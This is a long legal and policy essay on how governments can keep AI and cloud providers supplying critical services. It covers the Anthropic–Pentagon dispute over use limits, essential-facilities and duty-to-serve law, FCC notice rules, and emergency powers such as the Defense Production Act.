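A fixed limit gives a supplier little to bargain with. The customer can read the limit before buying and work out how doing without the excluded service will affect it. The supplier has no later decision to make, so it can't offer a favourable one in return for something else. A cloud company that never hosts facial recognition has no special hold over a finance ministry that is planning a levy, but it would have one if it decided each month which ministries could use facial recognition.

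Anthropic's limits mostly pass this test. They had been in its terms for the Pentagon from the start and concerned what its own product would do. In his February statement, Amodei said the company had never objected to particular military operations or tried to limit its technology "in an ad hoc manner".

Michael gave a different account of a meeting on 4 December 2025, at which he said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a limit. He described this as an "approval role" in operational decisions. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy. If Michael's account is accurate, Anthropic probably meant the offer as a concession. Yet it would have let someone at the company decide during an emergency whether to grant an exception, which gives a supplier more power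 than a limit without exceptions, even though the latter is stricter.

Vague wording has a similar effect. Police hunting a bomber might want to run every licence-plate sighting in a city through a model for one week, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that is mass surveillance. Letting the supplier decide gives it a veto over each borderline case, but if the customer decides, the limit may restrain very little. The D.C. Circuit's majority gave weight to this kind of doubt when it cited the dispute over the overseas operation.

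Trained refusals are the hardest form to classify. They are fixed in one sense, because the installed model doesn't change. But nobody can list in advance every prompt the model will decline, and a commander may discover one at a bad moment. This is the majority's best point, although it is a reason to test every supplier's models, not just Anthropic's.

When planning, an agency can treat a supplier's clear and fixed limit as a missing feature and use another model for the excluded work. If the agency has to call the supplier to ask, it should assume that it won't get permission in time.

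## Using competition and utility law to keep a provider supplying

A company can normally choose its customers, so a government that loses an AI service may have only its contract to rely on. Competition law sometimes makes an exception and forces a company to share an essential facility, which is an input that rivals need and cannot duplicate. Utility law goes further by imposing a duty to serve on certain companies, which must supply every eligible customer and may not stop without permission. Judges developed the essential-facilities doctrine for companies shut out of a market, and it does little for a ministry that has lost its tax system. A duty to serve would help much more, but American law does not yet impose one on cloud companies or model developers.

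### Essential facilities in American law

The essential facilities doctrine goes back to *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912). A group of companies had gained control of the bridges, ferry and terminals that trains needed to cross the Mississippi at St. Louis, and the Supreme Court ordered the group to admit other railways on fair terms.

A later case involved public bodies. The Otter Tail Power Company sold electricity in 465 of the 510 towns in its part of Minnesota and the Dakotas, under franchises lasting 10 to 20 years. When the franchises expired in four of the towns, residents voted to set up municipal systems. Two of these towns, Elbow Lake and Hankinson, could get wholesale electricity only over Otter Tail's lines. The company refused to sell them any or to carry electricity from other suppliers that were willing to sell.

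Elbow Lake built its own generating plant and persuaded the federal power regulator to order a connection. Hankinson asked the same regulator for help, but then withdrew its request and renewed Otter Tail's franchise, so coercive withholding seems to have worked there.

In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled four to three against Otter Tail because it had used its control of power lines to stop towns from replacing it as their local electricity retailer. The towns benefited because they were potential competitors. The Court's reasoning would not have covered a town that Otter Tail cut off over a local tax.

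A federal appeals court set out the usual test for an essential facilities claim in *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), a dispute over a long-distance company's access to local telephone networks. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) lists four conditions: a monopolist controls the facility, a competitor can't feasibly duplicate it, the monopolist denies the competitor access, and providing access is feasible. Narechania and Sitaraman think cloud infrastructure and foundation models could qualify, since most businesses can't afford to build their own, but they doubt that today's courts would agree.

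The main reason for doubt is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). Verizon had failed to process orders from rival telephone companies that used its network, and a law firm that was a customer of one rival sued. The Court said it had never recognised the essential-facilities doctrine and saw no need to recognise or reject it. It warned that forced sharing can discourage investment and that judges are badly placed to set prices and supervise access day by day. Regulators had already imposed $13m in penalties on Verizon, and the Court said the doctrine "serves no purpose" where the law already provides access.

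Three justices would have dismissed the case simply because the law firm was a customer. Any harm it suffered came through its telephone company, which was better placed to sue. The invented customs agency would have the same problem with its fraud alerts, which come from a domestic vendor that uses an American model. If the model's developer cut off the vendor, the vendor would be harmed directly and the agency only through the vendor.

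*Trinko* did leave room for a narrow exception, based on an earlier case about ski resorts in Aspen, Colorado. A company that owned three of the four mountains had ended a joint ticket it had sold for years with the fourth mountain's owner, and refused to sell its rival tickets even at the full retail price. This suggested that it was sacrificing profit to damage a competitor. A cloud company that refuses to renew a ministry's contract, after renewing it four times, also sacrifices profit, but it does so to defeat a tax rather than to damage a competitor.

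### The European tests

European Union law started out almost as strict. In *Bronner* (1998), which Noerr's *Easier access to (non-)essential digital platforms and other facilities* (2025) calls a landmark, an Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger publisher's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice said the publisher would have to share the network only if it was indispensable, the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from the smaller newspaper, and the refusal had no objective justification. The smaller newspaper lost because it could still use the post, shops and kiosks, even if they were less convenient.

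The European Commission had more success against Microsoft, which it fined €497m in 2004, partly for withholding data from rivals (Reuters, *Google loses fight on Android Auto access, bodes ill for Big Tech*, 2025). The rivals needed the data to make their office server software work properly with Windows. The EU's lower court upheld the decision in 2007 and accepted that the Commission could act before Microsoft had driven its rivals out of the market.

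In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union relaxed the indispensability test for digital platforms. In 2018 the Italian energy group Enel had asked Google to make an app for finding and booking charging stations work with Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, and Italy's competition authority fined it more than €102m. The court held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23 Alphabet and Others* (2025) that access need not be indispensable if the owner built the platform for other companies to use as well and access would make the app more attractive to consumers.

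Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) explains that the Court distinguished *Bronner* because the publisher in that case had built the delivery network for itself. Google could still refuse access if it would endanger the platform's security or was technically impossible. Otherwise, Google had to build whatever was needed to provide access within a reasonable time, and could charge for the work.

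A developer that sells access to its model through a public interface has built the model for others to use. A company that makes AI applications could therefore rely on the Android Auto ruling if the developer refused it access. The company would still have to show that the refusal could hinder competition, but not that it had already lost customers.

### Applying the tests to a government

A ministry cut off from a leading model would have trouble proving dominance, indispensability or harm to competition, the three stages of a typical claim.

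*Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (Ramzanali, 2026) puts Amazon's share of cloud revenue at 29 per cent, Microsoft's at 20 and Google's at 13. European courts presume dominance at a market share of 50 per cent, and American courts rarely find monopoly power below that. Shares for AI models depend on whether one counts business spending, consumer use or requests, so a leading developer might look dominant on some measures but not others.

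The ministry could argue for a narrower market, such as the market for models that pass the ministry's own tests. In a 1992 case about Kodak copiers, the US Supreme Court let repair companies argue that owners who had already bought a machine were locked in to a separate market for its parts and service. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in July 2025 that fewer than 1 per cent of cloud customers switch provider each year, which would support a similar argument. But the repair companies competed with Kodak, whereas the ministry is a customer of the provider.

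Indispensability is harder to show because courts ask whether a substitute is possible, but a ministry needs to know how soon it would work. The finance ministry in the tax example can replace its provider in 90 days, so a judge could reasonably compare it to the Austrian newspaper, which had other, less convenient ways to reach its readers. The claim would then fail, even though the ministry would lose $1,800m while waiting for the substitute if it had no fallback.

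The claim is weakest on harm to competition. The cloud company doesn't compete with a ministry that collects taxes, so cutting off the ministry excludes nobody from a market. That would change if the government ran a public cloud that competed with the company, as the towns competed with Otter Tail. It might also change if the company had cut off the ministry for testing a rival's model.

European law gives customers of a dominant supplier two further arguments. In *United Brands* (1978), the Court of Justice held that a dominant banana supplier could not stop supplying a long-standing customer whose orders were normal. The supplier had cut off a Danish distributor for promoting a rival brand. The EU treaty also lists examples of abuse, one of which is making a contract depend on obligations unrelated to its subject. Authorities normally use this clause against companies that force customers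 to buy a second product. The wording fits well when a provider threatens to stop hosting a government's tax system unless the government drops a levy, but using the clause against a political demand would be new.

### Years of litigation, days of outage

Even a strong competition claim would take far too long to restore a service.

| Case | Began | Main rulings | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otter Tail | Government sued in 1969 | Trial court 1971, Supreme Court 1973 | 2 to 4 years |
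| MCI v. AT&T | MCI sued in 1974 | Appeals court 1983 | 9 years |
| Microsoft in the EU | Rival complained in 1998 | Commission 2004, court 2007 | 5 to 9 years |
| Android Auto | Enel asked for access in 2018 | Italian fine 2021, EU ruling 2025 | 3 to 6 years |

After the EU ruling, the Android Auto case went back to Italy's highest administrative court, which upheld the authority's decision, according to Conventus Law's *The Administrative Court of Appeal Has Confirmed the AGCM's Decision*.

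Interim measures, which order a company to keep supplying until the case is decided, are a partial solution. An American judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or so. But the claimant must usually show that it is likely to win, which would be hard for a ministry that cannot show harm to competition. If the ministry's contract has not expired, a breach of contract claim would be a better basis for the order.

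The European Commission can impose interim measures when serious and irreparable damage to competition is imminent. It first used its current power in 2019, against the chipmaker Broadcom, less than four months after opening an investigation. In December 2025, about a month after it began considering an interim order, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that would have shut rival AI chatbots out of WhatsApp. A month is quick for a competition authority, but a month without the tax system would cost the ministry with no fallback about $600m.

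A specialised regulator may act sooner than a competition court. OpenJurist's *Towns of Alexandria Minnesota v. Federal Power Commission* recounts that the power regulator gave Elbow Lake a temporary connection and later made it permanent, without waiting for the antitrust case to finish.

Competition law can still affect whether a company makes a threat. In one version of the leverage estimate, stopping the tax system would cost the company $187m and backing down would cost it $200m, so its threat was credible. A one-in-seven chance of a $100m fine, roughly the size of Italy's fine on Google, would raise the cost of stopping by $14m to about $201m, more than the cost of backing down, and the threat would become a bluff. Few real disputes will have costs this close, and a company may care less about a fine that is six years away.

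Competition and utility law don't help if the provider is obeying another state. A European court could not have restored access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 without requiring the company to defy American export controls.

### The duty to serve, and permission to stop

Long before competition law existed, English judges required innkeepers, ferrymen and carriers of goods to serve anyone who would pay a reasonable price. American legislatures later imposed similar duties on railways, telephone companies and local electricity suppliers. A business that must carry for the whole public is called a common carrier. It can still refuse dangerous cargo or customers who will not pay, so the duty would not have protected Guinea-Bissau from losing its electricity over unpaid bills.

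Unlike the finance ministry when its hosting contract expires, a common carrier's customers don't need to show that the carrier is excluding a rival or has renewed their contract before.

Under Section 214 of the Communications Act, an American telephone carrier may not "discontinue, reduce, or impair service to a community, or part of a community" without a certificate from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Before issuing one, the FCC must find that the change will not harm the public's present or future convenience and necessity. Since the words "reduce" and "impair" cover partial cuts, a similar rule for AI could also apply to a provider that quietly lowered quotas or substituted a weaker model.

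The normal procedure has four steps.

| Step | Timing |
|---|---|
| The carrier notifies customers and sends copies of its application to the Secretary of Defense, state regulators and governors | On or before the filing date |
| FCC staff ask for missing information or publish a notice of the application | Within ten business days, under a 2026 instruction |
| Customers and others can object | 15 days from the notice |
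| The carrier gets permission automatically, unless the FCC intervenes | On the 31st day after the notice |

The FCC's *Discontinuance of Telecommunications and/or Interconnected VoIP Service* explains the filing and notice steps. The FCC has automatically granted applications to discontinue service after 60 days for carriers it classes as dominant. In *Reducing Barriers to Network Improvements and Service Changes* (2026), adopted in March, it decided to apply other carriers' 31-day period to dominant carriers too. Much of the order took effect on 20 May, but the FCC indefinitely delayed the section containing the shorter period.

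In practice the procedure gives customers time more often than it keeps a service running. Dominant carriers have filed about 12 applications a year since 2013, and about a tenth drew objections. The FCC took only three out of the automatic process, and later granted those too. One of the five factors the FCC weighs is whether a replacement is available, so carriers might not apply when customers have no adequate one. The low number of refusals therefore doesn't prove that the rule is weak.

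The rule has a gap for emergencies. If conditions beyond a carrier's control interrupt service, the carrier can apply for permission up to 65 days afterwards. Under a similar rule for AI, a foreign export order would probably count as such a condition.

Section 214 also protects communities rather than individual customers, and a provider might pressure a government by closing only one ministry's account. Other parts of the same act are more useful in that case because they require carriers to serve on reasonable request and forbid unreasonable discrimination between customers.

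The written rule for gas pipelines is stricter. Under section 7 of the Natural Gas Act, a pipeline company may not abandon a service until the federal regulator has held a hearing and found that the gas supply is running out or that the public convenience permits the company to stop. In *Sunray Mid-Continent Oil v. Federal Power Commission* (1960), the Supreme Court confirmed that a supplier's duty could continue after its sales contract had expired. A ministry whose AI provider refused to renew its contract would want this protection.

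Since 1992 the regulator has let pipeline companies end most transport contracts on expiry without a separate application. But a customer with a long-term contract can usually keep its capacity by matching the best competing offer. A similar right would make it much harder for a cloud company to pressure a government by refusing to renew its contract, because the ministry could keep the service by paying what another customer would pay.

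### What a notice period is worth

Suppose the finance ministry has no fallback, but starts replacing the tax system as soon as it learns of a planned stoppage. With 31 days' notice, it goes without the system for the remaining 59 days and loses $1,180m. If the chance that the company will go through with the stoppage is 0.3, the expected loss is $354m, so conceding for $200m is still cheaper.

With 60 days' notice, the outage lasts 30 days and the expected loss falls to $180m, so the ministry can refuse. The difference between the FCC's two periods would therefore change the ministry's decision. A ministry with the weaker fallback could refuse even with 31 days' notice, because its expected loss would be about $106m.

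A notice requirement also has benefits that these figures don't include. The provider must announce and explain its plan, which makes a private threat to a minister harder to carry out. Customers can object together, and the company has to keep supplying while the dispute is public. But the calculation assumes that the provider obeys the rule, and a foreign company that is leaving the country anyway may not.

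### Proposals to treat AI providers as utilities

Narechania and Sitaraman want legislators to set rules for AI markets in advance, because antitrust cases come after the damage is done. They draw their proposals from railway, telephone and electricity law. Structural separation would stop a cloud company from owning businesses that depend on its cloud, such as model development. Equal-access rules would make cloud and model providers serve all customers at published prices. Interoperability rules would make it easier to switch providers, and the EU already has some for cloud services.

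Several groups have made similar proposals for cloud computing. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* proposes legislation that includes separation and neutrality rules, and points to the Defense Department's dependence on cloud companies. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* compares cloud companies to the early railways, which made secret deals with favoured shippers until regulators required open prices.

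An equal-access requirement would do the most to prevent coercive withholding. Under it, a cloud company that hosts tax systems for other countries could not refuse to serve one ministry over a levy, or quote it an absurd price. Separating the company's businesses would still let it close the ministry's account, but would make it harder to threaten a cutoff of cloud services, models and office software all at once.

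A duty to serve could also abolish legitimate limits on use. If a developer had to supply every lawful use, the Pentagon would get what Hegseth demanded from Anthropic. Legislators could avoid this by allowing limits that the provider publishes before the sale and applies to every customer, while forbidding case-by-case decisions. Carriers have long been able to refuse dangerous cargo under similar rules.

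AI has several competing suppliers, whereas a town usually has one electricity network. This competition weakens the case for controlling prices, but it does less to weaken the case for advance notice, because a ministry with six possible suppliers may still need 90 days to switch. The FCC drew a similar distinction in its 2026 order. It noted that the traditional local carriers now have a minority of the voice market, but declined to abolish the permission requirement in general, because without objections from customers it could not confirm that each area had an adequate replacement.

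Marciniak suggests looking at dependence instead of size. The danger is greatest when people need a service, can't easily replace the provider, can't see how it makes decisions, and have no effective way to challenge them. Regulators could use these conditions to decide which services to cover.

Fast product change is a more serious problem for a permission rule. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that the industry's structure is stable even when its products are not, which is a good answer for rules about ownership and access. But developers routinely retire model versions, and an official who had to approve each retirement could force a company to keep running old models on expensive processors. The FCC made the same complaint about copper telephone lines, which carriers had to maintain for a shrinking number of customers. A workable rule could let a developer retire a version without permission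 once the customer's own tests show that the replacement meets its needs.

Regulation might also protect the largest providers, which can afford lawyers and compliance staff. A start-up might avoid government work if it could not leave freely. Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge that rules can create barriers to entry, but argue that waiting to regulate gives dominant companies time to entrench themselves. Exempting small providers would reduce the problem, but would also exempt some that are hard to replace.

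They also expected open-source models to fall behind quickly and remain dependent on the big companies' clouds and chips. The models have kept up better than predicted, but the point about infrastructure is stronger, because an agency that downloads a model still needs somewhere to run it.

The FCC (2009) has already extended the discontinuance rules to a newer technology, internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary network. Extending them to AI would be much harder. In January 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's net neutrality rules, holding that internet access is an "information service", which the law does not treat as common carriage. The statute defines that term to include storing, processing and generating information, which closely describes what cloud computing and AI models do. A duty to serve would therefore almost certainly need a new act of Congress.

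The European Commission can use more existing law. In November 2025 it opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act, which already applies to Apple. The act could make it easier to leave a provider, but it does not generally require providers to keep supplying a government.

A legislature that doubts the case for full utility regulation could begin with a much narrower rule requiring large providers to give 60 days' notice before stopping or degrading a listed public service. A regulator could extend the period if no adequate replacement is ready. To make good use of the 60 days, the ministry running the service would need to know which system it was moving to by the start of the notice period.

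## Compelling service in an emergency

A notice period does not help if the provider ignores it. Many governments can order a company to keep supplying and punish it if it refuses. They have used such orders on power stations, gas sellers and refineries, but there is no public example of one that kept an AI service running.

### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

The US Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War. Title I lets the president issue priority orders, which make a company supply the state ahead of its other customers. Most are routine, and the Pentagon places roughly 300,000 a year.

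The buyer adds a priority rating, a delivery date and a signed statement to an ordinary contract. A supplier that normally sells the product must usually accept, and can't charge the government more than it charges others. It has 10 or 15 working days to answer, depending on the rating, though an agency responding to a disaster can demand an answer within six hours. The supplier must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so a model developer could use the rating to get processors from a cloud company.

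Title I also contains two broader powers. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the president can make a company accept a contract it doesn't want, and can allocate materials, services and facilities among users. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War but has rarely allocated anything since, so courts have said little about how far these powers go.

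Presidents have delegated the powers by industry. Under a 2012 order, the Agriculture Department covers food, the health department covers medical supplies, and the Commerce Department covers most other things, including computing. Commerce lets the Pentagon and other agencies place priority orders. President Trump has since allowed the Interior and Energy departments to use the energy powers independently of each other, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026). American states and cities can't issue orders themselves, so they have to persuade a federal agency to issue them.

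An order must promote the national defence, a term Congress has repeatedly broadened (testimony to the House Financial Services Committee, 2025). It now includes preparing for disasters and protecting critical infrastructure. It probably covers a national tax system but almost certainly not a library catalogue.

Wilfully disobeying an order is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large cloud company. Its executives would worry more about prison or a court injunction, since defying a judge can bring much larger penalties. The Act also protects a company that obeys from lawsuits by customers whose service it had to delay.

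The Act's main weakness is that most of it expires unless the U.S. Congress renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two recent lapses, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. According to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), Trump signed a spending law on 2 September 2026 that moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December, so the Act had six days left on 5 December.

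During a lapse in the Defense Production Act, agencies can't issue new priority-rated contracts, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. They can arguably still place orders under existing rated contracts, and the protection from lawsuits continues. An agency that depends on an AI provider would therefore be safer signing a rated contract in advance than planning to issue one in a crisis.

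A bill before Congress would extend the Act to September 2031 but narrow Title I. A House committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that the president could use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This limit might not restrain a president much, because presidents can declare national emergencies on their own and dozens are already in force.

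### Emergency orders for electricity

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act is narrower than the Defense Production Act, but it is permanent. In a war or an emergency, such as a shortage of electricity or fuel, the energy secretary can order companies to generate, deliver or transmit power without a prior hearing. If the companies and their customers can't agree on a price, the federal energy regulator sets one. An order that conflicts with environmental law expires after 90 days, but the secretary can renew it.

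In May 2025 the Energy Department used section 202(c) to stop a Michigan coal plant, J.H. Campbell, from closing eight days later. It then renewed the order every 90 days for the rest of the year. The owner put the net cost at $80m by the end of September, and the regulator let it recover such costs from electricity customers across much of the Midwest. Michigan's attorney general challenged the order, arguing that there was no emergency.

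The Campbell case shows that an emergency power can keep a company in a market it has decided to leave, and for much longer than the word "emergency" suggests. Computing has no equivalent of section 202(c).

### California in the winter of 2000 and 2001

California had opened its wholesale electricity market to competition in the late 1990s but largely froze the prices its big utilities could charge households. Average wholesale prices then rose from about $30 a megawatt-hour in December 1999 to about $377 in December 2000, and the two largest utilities, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) and Southern California Edison, ran up billions in debt. Generators began to hold back power because they feared the utilities would never pay for it.

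On 14 December the energy secretary, Bill Richardson, used section 202(c) to order dozens of generators and traders to sell to California's grid operator. The operator first had to certify that it couldn't buy enough in the market. Suppliers then had to offer whatever they had left after serving their own firm customers.

Gas sellers had the same fear, and in January they started refusing to deliver to PG&E, which also supplied gas to millions of homes and to power stations. On 19 January, President Clinton's last full day in office, the government invoked the Defense Production Act and a gas emergency law to order companies that had recently sold gas to PG&E to keep selling to it. The Bush administration extended the gas and electricity orders once, to 7 February, and then let them expire, by which time the electricity orders had lasted 55 days.

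The companies ordered to sell were still owed payment, but they bore the risk that PG&E and Edison would go bankrupt. PG&E did so in April 2001, though its creditors were eventually paid. Most of the cost fell on California's electricity customers. The state had begun buying power itself that January and later borrowed about $11bn to pay for it. Customers repaid the debt through a charge on their bills for nearly two decades.

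Parts of northern California still had rolling blackouts on 17 and 18 January, because the orders could not add power stations. They did give the state time to become a buyer that suppliers trusted. When the orders expired, the grid operator asked a federal court to make reluctant generators keep selling. It won a temporary order within days, but an appeals court suspended a later injunction in April.

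An order might resolve a similar payment dispute with an AI provider, since the processors would already exist and the provider would only be unwilling to supply them. It would help less in a general shortage of computing, when giving one agency priority means taking capacity from someone else. California's case is also weak evidence of how a provider trying to change government policy would resist an order, because California's suppliers mainly wanted assurance of payment. Later investigations found that some traders had manipulated the market, but they did so to raise prices.

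### Requisition in France

French prefects, who represent the national government in each region, can requisition goods, services and people when public order or safety is at risk and their ordinary powers are not enough. Refusing is punishable by up to six months in prison and a €10,000 fine. A company that provides its usual service under requisition is paid its normal commercial price.

In October 2022, strikes at refineries left many French petrol stations empty. The government requisitioned a few workers at an Esso fuel depot in Normandy, and a court in Rouen rejected the union's challenge the next day.

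The courts limit what officials can demand. During a similar strike in 2010, a court suspended an order covering nearly all the staff of the Grandpuits refinery because it in effect restored normal service instead of just meeting essential needs. The prefect replaced it with a narrower order. Likewise, a French official would do better to demand only the part of an AI service that keeps benefit payments running than to demand the whole product.

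France widened its national requisition law in 2023 to cover threats to activities essential to the life of the nation. The law could plausibly apply to a data centre in France and the engineers who run it. American priority orders don't apply to individual workers, because the Defense Production Act excludes employment contracts.

### Taking over the company

A government can also take control of the business itself. In July 1918, when telegraph workers were threatening to strike during the First World War, Congress authorised President Wilson to take over the country's telephone and telegraph systems. The Post Office ran them for a year from 1 August.

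In practice the companies' own managers stayed in charge, and the government guaranteed the companies compensation. Callers paid higher rates, and the Treasury also had to cover a deficit. In April 1919 about 8,000 telephone operators in New England went on strike over pay, cutting off most of the region's telephone service for six days. The postmaster general, who controlled the network, had to offer them a raise because taking over the equipment had not given the government the labour needed to run it.

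On 8 April 1952, hours before a planned strike, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills, without authorization from Congress, to protect supplies for the Korean War. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three on 2 June that the seizure was unlawful, because no statute allowed it and Congress had rejected such a power five years earlier. The government held the mills for most of the 55 days before the ruling. A company can therefore lose control of its business for as long as an emergency lasts, even if it wins in court.

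The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Truman hadn't met its conditions when he seized the steel mills, and Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that Congress let the power expire in 1953. Two older statutes might still support a takeover. One, written for factories, lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. The other covers communications networks during a war or the threat of one. A president who used either to seize a data centre would be relying on an untested reading of the law.

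### What an order could reach inside an AI company

An order to keep supplying an existing AI service on its existing terms is the easiest kind to defend. The developer already sells access, so the government is only asking for priority over other customers, and Rozenshtein describes the authority to require that as well established. Such an order covers the most obvious form of coercive withholding, in which a provider cuts off the government but still sells the service to everyone else.

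Removing a use limit is more contentious. The government can argue that this changes only the contract, not the model, and that the Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president finds necessary. The company can answer that its restrictions are part of the service and that it sells nobody an unrestricted version. The regulations also let a supplier reject a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power gives the government the better argument, though not a decisive one.

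Suppliers can normally reject orders for things they don't supply, so a company that only sells access to its model over the internet could argue that it doesn't have to hand over the weights. That argument is weaker for a company such as Anthropic, which already delivered a finished model for installation on Pentagon systems.

Retraining a model to remove its safeguards looks much more like making a new product. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, notes that federal agencies have claimed they can force companies to make things they don't ordinarily make. Baker argues that Congress would have needed to write that power clearly into the Act, and did not. The Supreme Court's recent reluctance to find sweeping powers in vague statutes, which helped to defeat Trump's emergency tariffs, supports his reading. The government's best answer is that the Act's definition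 of "services" includes developing critical technology.

In March 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Trump ordered officials to make General Motors accept contracts for ventilators, which it had never sold. The company was already preparing to build them with a specialist manufacturer, so no court had to decide whether it could have refused.

Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), three lawyers, describe the threat to use the Act against Anthropic as an attempt to make a company redesign its product's safety architecture. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, called it "the quasi-nationalization of a frontier lab", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Is Trying To Make an Example* (2026). Both descriptions fit forced retraining much better than an order to keep a service running.

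The government can't easily use an order to obtain a model that its developer hasn't released. It can demand priority access to a new version once the developer sells it to anyone, but the developer could keep that version for its own use. The government could use the Act's information-gathering powers to find out about the model, as the Biden administration did in 2023 when it required developers to report on their training runs. It would still have to argue that an unreleased model is something the company supplies.

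Compelled work may also be poor. An agency can check whether a steel company has delivered 10,000 tonnes, but would struggle to tell whether a resentful team had done its best to train a model.

The government also cannot stop the team from leaving. American law excludes employment contracts from the Act, and the Thirteenth Amendment bars forced labour. Engineers who objected to an order could resign the same day, and the company would have to try to obey without them. A retraining project could collapse immediately, while a running service might last for weeks or months, depending on how much daily attention it needs.

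### Speech and compensation

A developer ordered to retrain its model would probably also argue that the government was forcing it to speak, on the grounds that deciding what a model will and won't write is an editorial choice, like a newspaper's. The closest precedent for software is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write code to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York rejected one such request because Congress had not given the courts that authority. But the FBI relied on a general statute about court orders, while the Defense Production Act explicitly lets the government compel companies.

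The government could reply that it is regulating a product, and that nobody thinks a model's answers in a classified system are the developer's own opinions. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some of platforms' choices about how to arrange posts as protected speech, but several justices doubted that this extends to every algorithm. Rozenshtein considers the question unsettled for AI. The speech claim is much weaker against an order to continue an existing service, because the company has already chosen what the model will produce.

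The constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. A company that receives its usual price for its usual service has little more to claim. Model weights are different because their value depends on secrecy, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. If officials took a developer's weights and others then got hold of them, the government could owe billions. A temporary takeover can also be expensive. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Court held that the army had to pay for the customers a laundry lost while the army used its plant, as well as for the building and machines.

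Customers whose orders are displaced by the government's have less protection. In 1923 the Court refused compensation to a company that lost a valuable steel contract when the government took the mill's entire output. If an agency took most of a developer's capacity, a hospital using the same model would probably have no claim against the government, and the Act would also protect the developer from the hospital's claim.

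Rozenshtein reports that a developer would most likely respond to an order by complying under protest and asking a judge to suspend it, which can take only days. If so, the service would stay on while the two sides argued, and an agency worried about continuity would get most of what it needed even if it lost the case a year later.

### When the provider is abroad

All these powers depend on the government having people or property within its reach. A court in Washington can threaten an American cloud company's executives with prison, but a foreign finance ministry can pressure only the company's local subsidiary. The subsidiary's staff may lack access to the systems that control the service and so be unable to obey even if they want to.

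The ministry could seize a local data centre. It would get the building and processors, but the data may be encrypted and the control software may run in another country. The processors would still be useful if the ministry already had an open-weight model and engineers who could run it.

Locally operated clouds offer more protection. France could requisition Google's joint venture S3NS and its French engineers to keep the existing software running, but it couldn't requisition Google's future updates. The European Union has a similar problem with chips. Its 2023 Chips Act lets the European Commission issue priority orders to certain plants in a crisis, but the most advanced AI processors come mainly from Taiwan.

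A foreign order can also conflict with the law of the provider's home country. A British order to restore Anthropic's two suspended models in June 2026, for example, would have conflicted with US law. Anthropic would almost certainly have obeyed the US government, because its headquarters, staff and most of its computing are in the United States.

Allies can ask the United States to use its powers over American suppliers on their behalf. The Defense Production Act's definition of national defence includes military and critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, and the Pentagon has arrangements with Britain and more than a dozen other countries under which each side can request priority deliveries. These arrangements are not binding and mainly concern defence goods. They might help an allied army whose American supplier had fallen behind, but they would do little for a finance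 ministry in a dispute over a levy on American companies, because the American government might well want the levy to fail.

### How an unused power weakens a threat

A government can benefit from the power to issue an order without using it. Baker observes that the availability of a power can be "sufficient leverage to achieve a result through consultation".

Suppose the finance ministry and its cloud company are in the same country, and an order would restore the tax system within three days. With no fallback, the ministry would lose only $60m, much less than the $200m cost of conceding, so it should refuse even if the company is certain to carry out the threat.

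If the order fails, however, the ministry loses the full $1,800m. If the company is certain to stop the service, refusing is cheaper only when the ministry is at least 92 per cent sure that the order will succeed. If the chance of a stoppage is 0.3, 65 per cent is enough. A ministry might reasonably have that much confidence in a tested law when the provider is domestic, but it would be rash to assume the same of a foreign provider.

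The company can make the same calculation. It has little reason to threaten a stoppage if it expects the ministry to refuse and the government to restore service by the third day. It would have to pay the levy anyway, and the stoppage would only add damages, angry customers and perhaps a criminal case.

This power is useful, but it can also be abused. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Defense Production Act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Companies that fear being forced to provide service may also avoid government work, although this would not protect them from an order to accept a contract.

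Legislators could reduce both risks with a narrow law that lets the government order a provider to continue a listed service for 90 days, at the last agreed price and under the last agreed use limits. The tax system would keep running, and a developer that had barred mass surveillance would not have to allow it. If the government wanted the limits removed, it would have to ask the legislature separately.

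## Writing continuity into contracts and regulation

An agency can add a continuity clause to its next contract without waiting for new law. Such a clause keeps a service running or makes it easier to leave. An emergency order, by contrast, needs a statute, a minister willing to use it and a provider the government can compel. A single town council is unlikely to change a large cloud company's standard terms, but a ministry or fifty councils buying together might.

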